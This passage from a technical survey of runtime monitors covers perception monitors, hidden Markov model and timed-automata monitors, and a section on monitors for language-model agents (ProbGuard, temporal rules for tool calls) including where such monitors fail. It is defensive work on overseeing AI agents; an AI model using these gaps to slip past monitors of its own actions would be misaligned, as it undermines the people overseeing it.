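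They compare a *rolling* monitor, which estimates the seven current margins at each step and stores them, with a *semantic-basis* monitor, which directly estimates the margins of 70 temporal statements, such as "the front was clear throughout the last 16 steps". They prove that, if the rule for combining these statements must preserve bounds, no representation with less information can support every formula built from them with "and" and "or". The rolling monitor's task is easier to learn, but over a long period its radius has to cover the worst of many separate errors.

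The first test simulates a robot crossing the paths of three pedestrians, and the monitor receives overhead images of 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers used 5,000 runs for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, with α = 10%. The baseline in the table uses the same type of encoder but applies a union bound over all the margins the formula needs. The area in front of the robot was almost always clear, so an ideal monitor would certify nearly every step.

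| Front clear now and during the last … | Baseline: radius, steps certified | Rolling | Semantic basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.36, 86.7% | 0.21, 98.6% | 0.33, 98.9% |
| 4 steps | 3.76, 55.9% | 0.38, 95.8% | 0.39, 96.7% |
| 16 steps | 6.68, 36.2% | 2.25, 60.0% | 0.56, 87.4% |

These figures are for a guarantee that covers one randomly chosen step of a run. A belief-set monitor carries a wrong reading into later steps, so it needs a stronger guarantee that covers all steps of the run at once. With that guarantee, both designs certified only about 36% of steps for the 16-step formula.

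The second test used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 1,066 scenes for calibration and 567 for testing. The researchers drew the images as overhead views from the recorded positions, so the test left out glare, rain and everything else that makes camera images difficult. For every formula, the semantic-basis monitor had the smaller radius at a random step, while the rolling monitor had the smaller radius when the guarantee covered whole runs.

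The Waymo results also show that a monitor can meet an average guarantee and still miss many rare violations. One safety-critical condition held at 96% of steps, and 98.5% of the semantic-basis monitor's certificates for it were correct, well within the guarantee. Yet that monitor certified 31.9% of the steps at which the condition was violated, and the rolling monitor certified 10.4% of them. With the guarantee for whole runs, neither monitor certified any step with a violation in the test, but the share of all steps they certified fell to about half.

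The method assumes that whole runs are exchangeable. This is reasonable for the Waymo test, because the researchers drew the calibration and test scenes at random from the same part of the dataset, but it may not hold for a car in a new city. Calibration also requires the true margins, so someone has to measure the real distances on the calibration runs.

### Monitoring the conditions under which a network works

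An engineer can find out before deployment which conditions make a network fail and then watch for them during operation. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) combines two tools to do this. SYSAI, a statistical analysis framework, runs the system in a simulator under varied conditions, learns where it fails, and concentrates further tests near the boundary between success and failure. R2U2, a monitor on the vehicle, checks temporal formulas whose thresholds come from this analysis. When a formula is violated, a switch can replace the network with a fallback.

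The NASA and Boeing researchers applied this to a network that, much like TaxiNet, keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line of a runway. In the simulator, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than the training images, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow lay across the runway. Since this distribution shift can be detected with a clock, He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, turned it into a rule that allows operation only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. The 2.30 p.m. limit seems generous, since they report that performance drops after 2 p.m.

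Their main failure case is a piece of dirt or an insect on the camera lens. SYSAI placed a black square at different positions in the image and found that most positions did no harm. Two regions were risky, one near the horizon and the other near the front wheel, where the network probably looks for the centre line. The monitor uses this map in five steps:

1. A conventional program, with no learned parts, finds the blocked areas of the image.
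2. R2U2 compares them with the map of risky regions.
3. It adds up the overlaps, weighted by risk, and compares the total with a threshold.
4. Temporal formulas check that the obstruction persists and has no other explanation, such as darkness.
5. R2U2 combines the result with those of its other checks and sends a verdict to the switch.

A monitor that reacted to every spot of a certain size would raise many false alarms. In the 2024 version the switch can also choose a second network, which performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt. Another rule prevents the system from switching back and forth too often.

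A belief-set monitor could also use the map. While dirt covers a risky region, the monitor could treat the network's output as missing, because that output is likely to be wrong. It could use the clock to determine when a set of calibration images no longer applies.

R2U2's checks on the network's own outputs are weaker. One formula tolerates a heading outside the permitted range for less than 2 seconds. This filters out isolated errors, but not those caused by a shadow that misleads the network for a minute. Another formula raises an alarm if the aircraft is right of the line and heading further right for 10 seconds. The network estimates both position and heading, so a wrong but plausible estimate passes the check. He and Schumann add speed and position from the navigation system, but do not treat these measurements as verified.

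Neither paper reports how often the monitor detects an obstruction or raises a false alarm. The method also covers only the conditions that someone thought to simulate, and it gives no equivalent of the conformal guarantee for other conditions.

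## Monitors that report probabilities

A belief set records which states are possible but not how probable they are, which is too coarse when a sensor can be wrong at any step. Suppose a drone's rotor may crack at any moment, and a learned classifier sends a warning when it detects a crack from the sound of the motors. If the classifier sometimes warns about an intact rotor and sometimes misses a cracked one, both states remain possible after any series of readings. A monitor for "the rotor never cracks" then outputs "?" forever, even after a hundred warnings in a row.

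*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives a similar example, in which an aircraft is about to land while a maintenance vehicle crosses the runway. A perception module reports the vehicle on the right, then in the middle, then on the left. The belief set still contains the dangerous state, in which the vehicle is in the middle and the aircraft is close. But if the vehicle keeps moving, the paper's model gives this state a probability of about 0.0001. A monitor that reports this probability can let the aircraft land, while one that reports only whether the dangerous state is possible would have to send it around.

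### The hidden Markov model and its update

The usual model for this purpose is a *hidden Markov model*. It has a finite set of states and three sets of probabilities:

- *b*₀(*s*), the probability that the system starts in state *s*,
- P(*s*, *s*′), the probability that it moves from *s* to *s*′ in one step,
- O(*s*, *z*), the probability that the sensor gives the reading *z* in state *s*.

The model is "hidden" because the monitor receives only the readings. The model assumes that the next state and the current reading each depend only on the current state.

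In place of a belief set, the monitor stores a distribution *b*, which gives each state a probability. At each step it first predicts the next state and then corrects the prediction using the reading *z*:

1. *b*⁻(*s*′) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) · P(*s*, *s*′)
2. *b*(*s*′) = *b*⁻(*s*′) · O(*s*′, *z*) / Σₜ *b*⁻(*t*) · O(*t*, *z*)

The prediction corresponds to the forward image of a belief set, and the correction corresponds to the intersection with the observation. If a reading is missing, the monitor skips the correction, which is sound as long as readings are equally likely to go missing in every state. If the denominator in the correction is zero, no state could have produced the reading, and the monitor can output "out-of-model".

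In the drone example, suppose the rotor is intact at the start and cracks with probability 0.05 at each step. A cracked rotor stays cracked. The classifier sends a warning with probability 0.1 if the rotor is intact and 0.8 if it is cracked. If it sends a warning at the first step, the weight of "cracked" is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 and the weight of "intact" is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so the probability of a crack is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 0.30.

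| Step | Reading | Belief set | Probability of a crack before the reading | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | warning | intact or cracked | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 | warning | intact or cracked | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 3 | no warning | intact or cracked | 0.81 | 0.48 |

The probability falls at step 3, although a crack can't heal, because the lack of a warning at that step makes it more likely that the first two warnings were false.

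The monitored property needs a time limit. With a 5% chance of cracking at each step, the rotor is bound to crack eventually, so the probability that it never cracks is zero even before the flight begins. Engineers therefore assign each state a *risk*, such as the probability of a crash within the next 20 steps, and the monitor reports the average risk, weighted by *b*.

The method predates its use with neural networks. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, trace it to work by Stoller and colleagues, whose monitors skipped events to save computing time and used a hidden Markov model to fill the gaps. In the paper's example, a Mars rover is due to receive a control message every 30 minutes. While the rover acts autonomously, 90% of messages are simple pings, and the rest change its speed or stop it. If a message is lost,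 there is a 90% probability that it was a ping. If the next message is a ping, the lost one was certainly a ping too, because mission control sends pings only in autonomous mode.

Wrong probabilities in the model can make the monitor overestimate or underestimate the risk of a crack. If wind raises the rate of false warnings from 0.1 to 0.3, the true probability of a crack after two warnings is 0.35, but the monitor still reports 0.80. If the classifier detects only 30% of cracks in cold weather, the true probability after three steps without a warning is 0.09, but the monitor reports 0.015. Errors that persist between readings can also make the estimate wrong, even if every number in the model is right on average. For example, if a loose panel rattles so that the second reading always repeats the first, the second warning adds no evidence and the probability of a crack is 0.33.

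None of these errors would produce an out-of-model verdict, because the model allows every reading in every state. The engineer can still watch the denominator, the probability the model assigned to the reading that arrived. A long series of readings that are improbable under the model is evidence against it but can't prove it wrong.

### Learning a small monitor and proving it correct

A vehicle can use a monitor built beforehand instead of computing these probabilities during the run. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (Van der Maas and Junges, 2025) shows how to construct, from a known model, a finite automaton that reads the observations and raises an alarm when the risk is too high. In the paper's example, a car has a sensor that recognises a dry road but can't distinguish ice from having left the road. The probability that the car is off the road is 0.10 after a dry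 reading and one icy reading, and 0.59 after a second icy reading. For an alarm threshold of 0.25 and up to three readings, an automaton that raises the alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct.

An automaton misclassifies a sequence of observations if it raises no alarm when the sequence's risk is above an upper threshold (a *missed alarm*), or raises one when the risk is below a lower threshold (a *false alarm*). Either answer is acceptable when the risk is between the thresholds. The automaton is correct if it misclassifies no sequence up to a fixed length, called the horizon.

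Simple rules often fail this test. For the drone, an engineer might set both thresholds to 0.5 and raise the alarm whenever the last two readings were warnings. But after a warning, a step without one and another warning, this rule doesn't raise the alarm even though the probability of a crack is 0.57.

Finding such a sequence is hard in general, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Van der Maas and Junges prove that checking a monitor is coNP-complete when the input size counts the horizon itself rather than its digits. A single misclassified sequence is a short proof that a monitor is wrong, but no known algorithm can always find one, or rule one out, in less than exponential time. Their proof encodes the problem of deciding whether a formula that joins several clauses with "and" can be satisfied. They build a model that picks one clause at random, which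 the observations don't reveal. The observations then give each variable a truth value, and the model reaches a dangerous state exactly if these values satisfy the chosen clause. The risk of the sequence is therefore the share of clauses that its values satisfy. A monitor that never raises an alarm misses a sequence with risk 1 exactly if the formula can be satisfied, so a fast way to check monitors would also be a fast way to decide satisfiability.

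To construct a correct automaton, they alternate learning and verification:

1. The learning algorithm, L*, asks whether the monitor should raise an alarm after particular sequences. The program answers by computing each sequence's risk from the model.
2. Once the answers determine an automaton, the program tests it on a small random sample of sequences, which quickly exposes crude errors.
3. If the sample reveals no error, a verifier searches all sequences up to the horizon for a missed or false alarm.
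4. If either search finds one, L* uses it as a counterexample and continues from the first step. Otherwise the automaton is correct.

The verifier treats the choice of each observation as a decision and uses a synthesis tool, PAYNT, to search for decisions that lead to a misclassification, instead of listing the sequences one by one.

The largest proofs covered 10²² sequences. For an airport model with 128 states and a horizon of 10, checking a correct 394-state monitor took 21 minutes for missed alarms and 8 minutes for false alarms. The horizon was the main obstacle. Checking a two-state monitor against a three-state model took at most a second for a horizon of 10 but 21 minutes for a horizon of 25. When up to 100,000 random tests replaced verification during learning, the resulting monitors missed alarms on 6 of 38 benchmarks. Allowing either answer for risks between 0.1 and 0.35 made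 the monitors two to five times smaller.

The proof holds only for the given model. If the rate of false warnings changes, the engineer has to learn a new automaton because, unlike a monitor that stores a distribution, the automaton outputs no number that the engineer could reinterpret. At ten readings per second, a horizon of 25 readings covers 2.5 seconds.

### Choices that have no known probability

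Engineers can often measure a sensor's error rate, but not how likely a driver is to pull out in front of an aircraft. A *Markov decision process* assigns probabilities to the outcomes of such choices but not to the choices themselves. The monitor must therefore consider every way the choices could have been made, and it reports the highest resulting risk.

Suppose the drone's pilot can fly gently, with a crack probability of 0.01 per step, or hard, with a probability of 0.10, and the monitor can't observe which. After two warnings, the probability of a crack is 0.42 if the pilot flew gently throughout and 0.90 if the pilot flew hard, so a cautious monitor reports 0.90.

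With more states, the monitor has to track a set of distributions. Junges and colleagues show that it only needs the extreme points of this set, but they construct models with 2*n* + 1 states that have 2ⁿ extreme points. The monitor can't safely discard distributions that currently look harmless, since later readings may make any of them the riskiest. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe. In one of their examples, dropping a state with probability ¼ makes the monitor treat the next reading as impossible.

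Their alternative is to store all the readings, unroll the model along them and use a model checker to find the choices that maximise the risk. This takes polynomial time, but its memory use grows with the length of the run, whereas a belief-set monitor stores only its two current sets.

### Models estimated from recorded runs

So far the engineer has supplied the probabilities. In practice they usually come from data, and the resulting model is an assumption like any other. The estimates are especially unreliable for rarely visited states, because the data contain few transitions from them.

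In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn an interval for each transition probability of a Markov model. The intervals narrow as data accumulate, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any probabilities within them allow. If the true probabilities all lie within their intervals, the reported risk is never lower than that from a monitor that uses the true probabilities. The learning program also computes the lowest possible risk for test sequences. Where the gap between the lowest and highest risk is wide, it simulates more runs through the states involved.

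They compared the interval model with ordinary models, which have a single estimate for each probability. In a benchmark with two robots, one of which tries to evade the other, the ordinary model underestimated the risk on almost half of the sequences, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. Most of the underestimates were small. But in a benchmark with regions that the simulation hardly ever reached, the ordinary model's risk estimates were low for some highly dangerous sequences. The interval monitor was slower, taking 20 milliseconds per estimate in one benchmark, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary monitor.

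Intervals protect against scarce data but not against a badly chosen set of states. They converge to the true probabilities only if the model has the right states and the data grow without limit. When Skurka and colleagues hid some of the system's variables from the learner, the interval monitor also underestimated the risk in one benchmark. On the largest benchmark that finished within 12 hours, every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's.

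A monitor can also learn during the run itself. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, does this for properties such as "the patrol robot visits the charging station infinitely often", on which a classical monitor outputs "?" for ever. The monitor observes the states directly and assumes that the system is a finite Markov chain in which every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. At each step it does the following:

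1. It builds the chain that makes the run so far most probable, which contains only the states and transitions it has seen.
2. It determines whether a continuation of the run in this chain satisfies the property. Fischer proves that the probability is always 0 or 1, so the monitor outputs "false" or "true".
3. It compares this chain with the most plausible chains that would give the opposite verdict and reports a lower bound on the likelihood ratio as its confidence.

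Fischer proves that the verdict is eventually correct and that the confidence then grows without bound. For the patrol robot, the danger is an exit to an area from which it never returns. If a state has such an exit with a probability of at least 1%, the chance of not taking it in 500 visits is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But if the true probability is 0.01%, below the assumed minimum, the robot would not take the exit in 95% of such runs, and the monitor's high confidence would be very little evidence that its verdict is correct. The method also needs the true states, so it doesn't suit a vehicle that must infer its position from camera images.

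### Predicting the behaviour of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, such as commands to a household robot or calls to software tools. The designer has no equations for the agent's behaviour but can record many runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses such recordings to predict whether an agent is heading for a violation.

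One of their rules is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

1. An expert defines the unsafe states. The program reduces each recorded state to a few true-or-false statements, in this case whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes have passed.
2. It counts the transitions between these abstract states. For example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, which gives about 17%. For the household agent, it adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that an unseen transition doesn't get probability zero.
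3. During a new run, a model checker computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current abstract state.
4. If this probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

This monitor, unlike the drone's, reads its abstract state directly, so its probabilities are only about the future. The researchers tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

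| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents most unsafe runs, but mainly by preventing the agent from finishing anything. A warning in the prompt keeps about four-fifths of the completed tasks and removes about two-thirds of the unsafe runs.

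The monitor was also tested on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. It raised an alarm before the violation in all seven scenarios that ended in one. With θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, three of them less than one second before. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came with θ = 0.7, but the monitor then also raised an alarm on every safe run. With θ = 0.5 the false-alarm rate was 75%.

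The predicted probabilities have little statistical support. Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs. They calculate that guaranteeing a prediction within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence, takes at least 530 runs for the household tasks, and that a weaker guarantee for driving takes between 185 and 1,016. More runs would not correct a poor choice of abstract states. An agent that has just been asked to fetch a parcel from the porch is more likely to leave the kitchen, but if the abstract states don't record the request, the model gives it the same probability of leaving as an agent that wasn't asked. The recorded runs also come from an agent without a monitor, so the predictions may no longer fit once a warning has changed the agent's prompt.

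### Temporal rules for recorded actions

Other recent work applies temporal rules directly to agents' actions, without probabilities. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks the order and parameters of an agent's tool calls. In its example, an agent that answers questions about code gives the same correct answer in two runs, but in one it never looks anything up. A rule requiring retrieval before the answer can distinguish the two runs, but a test that grades only answers can't. Designers can use the same specification to evaluate recorded runs and to block calls as they happen.

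*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that every run its enforcement mechanism ends with the result "safe" complies with the specification. The specification gives no protection against dangerous actions it omits.

Tool calls are easier to monitor than camera images because the software can log them exactly, but the log has to contain the events the rule refers to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules such as "an irreversible action on an object requires prior approval for that object" on recorded attacks from existing security benchmarks. The recordings mostly lacked approvals, timestamps and changes of state, so the temporal rules amounted to a list of risky actions, and a simple keyword filter would have given the same verdicts. This is more a limitation of the benchmarks than of temporal logic, but it means that a good score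 on them is not evidence that a monitor can check the order of events.

Propositions extracted from text can also be unreliable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which turns each message in a conversation into true-or-false statements and checks past-time LTL rules on the result. If it mislabels a message, the monitor checks the rules against an incorrect trace. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that assist military staff. It splits each policy clause into parts about where data and actions may be, order and timing, and the meaning of text. A separate monitor checks each part, and a four-valued logic combines the verdicts while recording where each came from. A reviewer can then see whether a reported violation depends on an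 interpretation of text or on a logged event.

### Confidence that design-time assumptions hold

Probabilities can also describe a proof's assumptions. The proof for the taxiing aircraft relied on assumptions about its starting position and its response to commands, which its monitor didn't check. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose estimating, during the mission, the probability that such assumptions hold. This confidence is a lower bound on the probability of safety, because the system is safe when all the assumptions hold and may still be safe when one fails.

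Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline by sonar and avoids obstacles. The proof of its safety uses six assumptions:

- A1: the vehicle is in a state for which the verification succeeded.
- A2: it responds to commands as the model predicts.
- A3: the error in the measured distance to an obstacle is within a limit.
- A4: the errors in the measured distance and heading relative to the pipeline are within limits.
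- A5: the detector misses no obstacle.
- A6: the detector reports no obstacle that isn't there.

Requiring all six at once would make the confidence needlessly low. If the detector reports no obstacle, A3 and A6 don't matter. If it reports one, A5 doesn't matter. The condition for safety is therefore

(¬*detected* ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (*detected* ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6).

The paper's printed formula swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the paper's explanation. A monitor built from this formula would leave out the possibility of a missed obstacle exactly when the detector reports a clear path.

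The next step is to combine the separate confidences into one. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) compares five ways to do this when all the assumptions have to hold, and leaves open which is best in general. The simplest is to multiply the confidences. If two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9 and are independent, both hold with probability 0.81. Without independence, the probability can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90, so the product is too high by at most 0.01. Assuming independence can cause a larger overestimate when a design relies on redundancy. If a system needs at least one of two sensors and each works with probability 0.9, the probability that at least one works is 0.99 if they fail independently, but only 0.90 if they always fail together, for example because of murky water.

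The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle, with two assumptions each. They measured how well the confidence separated safe runs from unsafe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the car, the product scored 0.78 and the separate monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67. For the underwater vehicle, the product scored 0.82, hardly better than the stronger monitor alone at 0.80. A method that learned from joint data on both monitors reached 0.92 there, but it performed worse than the product on the car and had large calibration errors.

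Ruchkin and colleagues also analyse what happens when the individual confidences are wrong. A monitor is *calibrated* if, for example, the assumption holds 80% of the times the monitor reports 0.8. The researchers adjust each monitor on recorded data and then bound the effect of the remaining error. If two monitors are each off by at most 0.1 and certain independence conditions hold, then when the product of their confidences is 0.95, both assumptions are guaranteed to hold with probability at least 0.72. When the product is 0.6, the guaranteed probability is only 0.25. The researchers therefore warn against treating low values as conservative estimates. Multiplying the confidences and squaring the result gave a safer estimate for the underwater vehicle, but for the car it still overstated the probability of safety by up to 0.18.

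These bounds require the limit of 0.1 to hold during the mission, but an engineer can check that limit only on recorded data. If all the recordings come from clear water, a monitor may keep reporting 0.9 in murky water even though its assumption holds only half the time there.

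## Time limits and numerical variables

A finite-state monitor measures time in steps, but a robot's deadlines are in seconds. At one step per millisecond, a 5-second deadline needs a counter with 5,000 values, and three such counters have over a hundred billion combinations of values. Temperatures and distances are even harder to track because a real-valued variable has infinitely many values. Cimatti and colleagues extended the belief-set method to numerical variables in 2021 and, with researchers at Aalborg University, to continuous time in 2024.

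### Deadlines in continuous time

In continuous time, a trace is an infinite sequence of events, each with a real-valued timestamp. Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) describes such traces by attaching time intervals to the operators of LTL. For example,

G(*stop* → F_[0,5] *standstill*)

requires every stop command to lead to a standstill within 5 seconds. The interval can't be a single point, so MITL can't express "exactly 5 seconds later". Every MITL formula has an equivalent timed automaton.

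A *timed automaton* is a finite graph with clocks that all run at the same speed. Each transition carries an event, may require a condition such as *x* ≤ 5, and may reset clocks to zero. The stop property needs only two locations (nodes of the graph) and one clock. The first *stop* leads from "idle" to "waiting" and sets *x* to zero. Further stop commands leave *x* unchanged, and *standstill* leads back to "idle" only if *x* ≤ 5. One clock is enough because a standstill that is in time for the oldest command is also in time for the later ones.

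The deadline in the stop property lets a monitor detect every violation. Without it, the monitor's verdict stays at "?". *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that uses only the formula's syntax. The engineer first rewrites the formula using "until" and "not". A monitor can detect every violation if every "until" without a time limit is inside an odd number of negations, and every satisfaction if each is inside an even number. In the stop property, only G has no time limit, and G φ stands for ¬(true U ¬φ), so its "until" is inside one negation. Removing the deadline adds a second "until" without a time limit, this one inside two negations, so the formula then meets neither condition.

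Passing time can decide a verdict even if no event arrives. If the robot receives a stop command at 2 seconds and nothing else happens, it has violated the property once the clock passes 7 seconds. Bollig points out that a monitor that changes state only when it reads an event can't detect this, so it may need timeouts. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025) show in *Time for Timed Monitorability* how to compute the minimum wait before a verdict is possible. Suppose *b* has to occur between 20 and 40 seconds, and the latest event was an unrelated one at 5.1 seconds. A verdict of "true" is then at least 14.9 seconds away and "false" at least 34.9, so the software can leave the monitor idle for 14.9 seconds.

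### Readings with uncertain timestamps

The 2024 method keeps the four verdicts and expresses the assumption K as a timed automaton. Cimatti and colleagues give each observation three parts: a formula that describes the event, the interval in which it occurred, and a count such as "exactly one" or "any number". The count allows for hidden events, such as any number of faults between two readings. The monitor still needs the order of the observations, even where their intervals overlap. It also can't use a reading until the reading's interval has ended, so an imprecise clock delays the verdict.

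One of their examples is a conveyor belt with a machine that works on each item for 8 to 10 seconds. After a hidden, permanent fault, it works for only 7 to 9 seconds. The property is G¬*fault*. The machine starts at exactly 1 second, and the timestamps of all later events are uncertain by 2 seconds:

- it stops between 8 and 10 seconds,
- the belt moves between 9 and 11 seconds,
- the machine starts again between 10 and 12 seconds,
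- it stops again between 16 and 18 seconds.

The last two readings alone show that the second task took between 4 and 8 seconds, which is just possible for a healthy machine. The monitor can rule out a healthy machine only by combining these readings with the first task. A healthy machine would have stopped no earlier than 9 seconds, so the second start would have been between 11 and 12 seconds.

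Clocks take real values, so a belief set can contain infinitely many states. The monitor therefore stores it as a finite collection of *zones*, which are lists of bounds on clocks and on the differences between clocks. Let *time* be the time since the beginning and *x* the time since the latest start. For a healthy machine, the zone after the second start is *x* = 0 and 11 ≤ *time* ≤ 12. Both clocks then advance at the same rate, so *time* − *x* stays between 11 and 12. A healthy machine stops when *x* is between 8 and 10, so *time* is then between 19 and 22.

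| State of the machine | Second start | Duration of the task | Possible second stop | Left after the reading "16 to 18" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fault | 11 to 12 | 8 to 10 | 19 to 22 | nothing |
| fault | 10 to 12 | 7 to 9 | 17 to 21 | 17 to 18 |

The monitor can therefore output "false" at 18 seconds. In 1,000 simulated runs with a faulty belt and the same timestamp uncertainty, it detected the fault after two observations in 93 runs and needed 77 observations in the slowest run. The simulated runs always satisfied K, so they don't show what happens if the true working times differ from those in K.

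The algorithm keeps three sets of zones: one for K alone, one for K combined with the property, and one for K combined with the negated property. For each observation, it lets time pass, intersects the zones with the transition's condition and the observed interval, and sets the required clocks to zero. As in the finite-state algorithm, it counts a state only if the state has a suitable infinite future, and the verdict depends on which sets are empty. Cimatti and colleagues prove that the verdict never becomes less definite when the assumption is stronger, the observation is more precise or more time has passed.

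### Announcing a missed deadline early

Their main test of early verdicts is a sequence of ten events, with 50 to 100 time units between consecutive events. The last event must occur within 675 units of the first. For example, a warehouse robot might pass ten checkpoints and have 675 seconds to get from the first to the tenth. In the following run, the robot is slow.

| Checkpoint | Seconds since the first | Earliest possible finish under K | Latest possible finish under K | Verdict under K | Verdict without K |
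|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 450 | 900 | ? | ? |
| 5 | 350 | 600 | 850 | ? | ? |
| 6 | 440 | 640 | 840 | ? | ? |
| 7 | 530 | 680 | 830 | false | ? |

At checkpoint 7, the three remaining stretches take at least 150 seconds, so the robot can't finish before 680 seconds. If the software queries the monitor between checkpoints, the verdict comes earlier, once more than 525 seconds have passed without the robot reaching checkpoint 7, because it is then certain to be late. This gives the operator 150 seconds' warning. A monitor without K can output "false" only after the deadline has passed.

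Cimatti and colleagues ran both monitors on a thousand random sequences that satisfied K. The table shows how many runs reached a verdict at each event.

| Event | False without K | True with K | False with K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 17 | 15 |
| 8 | 0 | 81 | 90 |
| 9 | 33 | 165 | 153 |
| 10 | 457 | 246 | 232 |

With K, the monitor reported 259 violations before the last event, compared with 33 without it. The monitor without K never outputs "true", because the first event could occur again and start a new deadline.

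The researchers implemented the algorithm in MoniTAal, a component of the timed-automata model checker UPPAAL. On a sequence of 100 events, 40 of them hidden, the monitor took an average of 25 microseconds per observation and at most 116. The time grew with each consecutive hidden event and fell at the next visible one. After 5,000 hidden events in a row, the time reached 32 milliseconds.

A large assumption slows the monitor much more. In another test, several jobs share two machines, and K describes every order in which the jobs can run.

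| Jobs | Locations in K | Symbolic states in the belief sets, at most | Longest response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 9 | 0.1 ms |
| 5 | 352 | 27 | 2.8 ms |
| 7 | 2,368 | 39 | 38.3 ms |
| 8 | 5,888 | 45 | 198.6 ms |
| 9 | 14,336 | 51 | 1,294.6 ms |

A symbolic state is a location together with a zone. The belief sets stayed small here, so the delay probably comes from the size of K. Belief sets can grow, though, because the number of zones can increase exponentially with the number of observations, even if every event is visible. The three test systems were small examples that the researchers designed themselves, and none involved a vehicle.

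### Assumptions with integers and real numbers

The 2021 method uses discrete steps again but allows variables with infinitely many values. Its example is a water heater that starts at 0 degrees. The temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on, until it reaches 100, and falls at the same rate while the heater is off. A fault switches the heater off for good. The monitor can observe the temperature and the switch-on command, but not the fault or whether the heater is on.

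Suppose the water has to reach 100 degrees within seven steps of the command. If it is still below 40 degrees after four steps, even the fastest heating can't add the more than 60 degrees needed in the remaining three, so the monitor outputs "false" three steps early. The monitor can also detect a violation when there is no deadline. If the temperature goes from 0 to 20 and then down to 10, the heater was on and has switched off, which under K only a fault can cause.

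The monitor again keeps two belief sets, but stores each as a formula of linear arithmetic. The forward image of a set *r* is the formula "there is a previous state that satisfies *r* and can lead to the present one". *Quantifier elimination* turns this into an equivalent formula without "there is". Suppose the heater is on and the temperature *t* is between 20 and 30. The next temperature *t*′ must then satisfy

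∃*t* (20 ≤ *t* ≤ 30 and 10 ≤ *t*′ − *t* ≤ 20).

The lower bounds on *t* are 20 and *t*′ − 20, and the upper bounds are 30 and *t*′ − 10. A suitable *t* exists exactly when each lower bound is at most each upper bound, which simplifies to 30 ≤ *t*′ ≤ 50.

Checking whether a belief set is empty is harder when the system has infinitely many states, because an algorithm generally can't compute in advance which states have a fair infinite future. The formula for a belief set may therefore describe states that have no such future. To handle this, Cimatti and colleagues start the combined system in the belief set and use a model checker to test whether all its fair traces satisfy the formula "false". Since no trace satisfies "false", this holds only if there are no fair traces, and the belief set is then effectively empty.

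Running the full model checker for every observation would take too long, so the program tries faster checks first. A solver tests whether the formula has a solution. If it does, *bounded model checking* searches for a fair trace that enters a loop within a limited number of steps. Such a trace proves that a belief set is not empty, and if the program finds one for each set, the verdict is "?". In a typical run, checking ends here for most observations. The program needs the full model checker only to confirm that a set is empty, and calls it at most twice per run, provided the bounded search finds a trace whenever one exists.

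The fastest version also reuses its search by adding each new observation to the existing problem and continuing from the length already reached. It doesn't need to retry shorter searches that failed, because an extra constraint can't make them succeed. When the problem becomes too long, quantifier elimination condenses the history into a new starting formula.

On a laptop, the version with incremental search took 0.9 seconds to check two properties on three observations of the water heater. The non-incremental version took 13 seconds, and a third version, which model-checks the whole record again each time, took 2.3 seconds. The third was this fast only because the record is so short. On the 55 LTL patterns from the earlier tests, with an integer and a real variable replacing two propositions, the incremental version was about ten times faster than the non-incremental one on runs of 50 states,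 but still far slower than the compiled finite-state monitors. Cimatti and colleagues suggest using the method where observations are infrequent, as on planetary explorers.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

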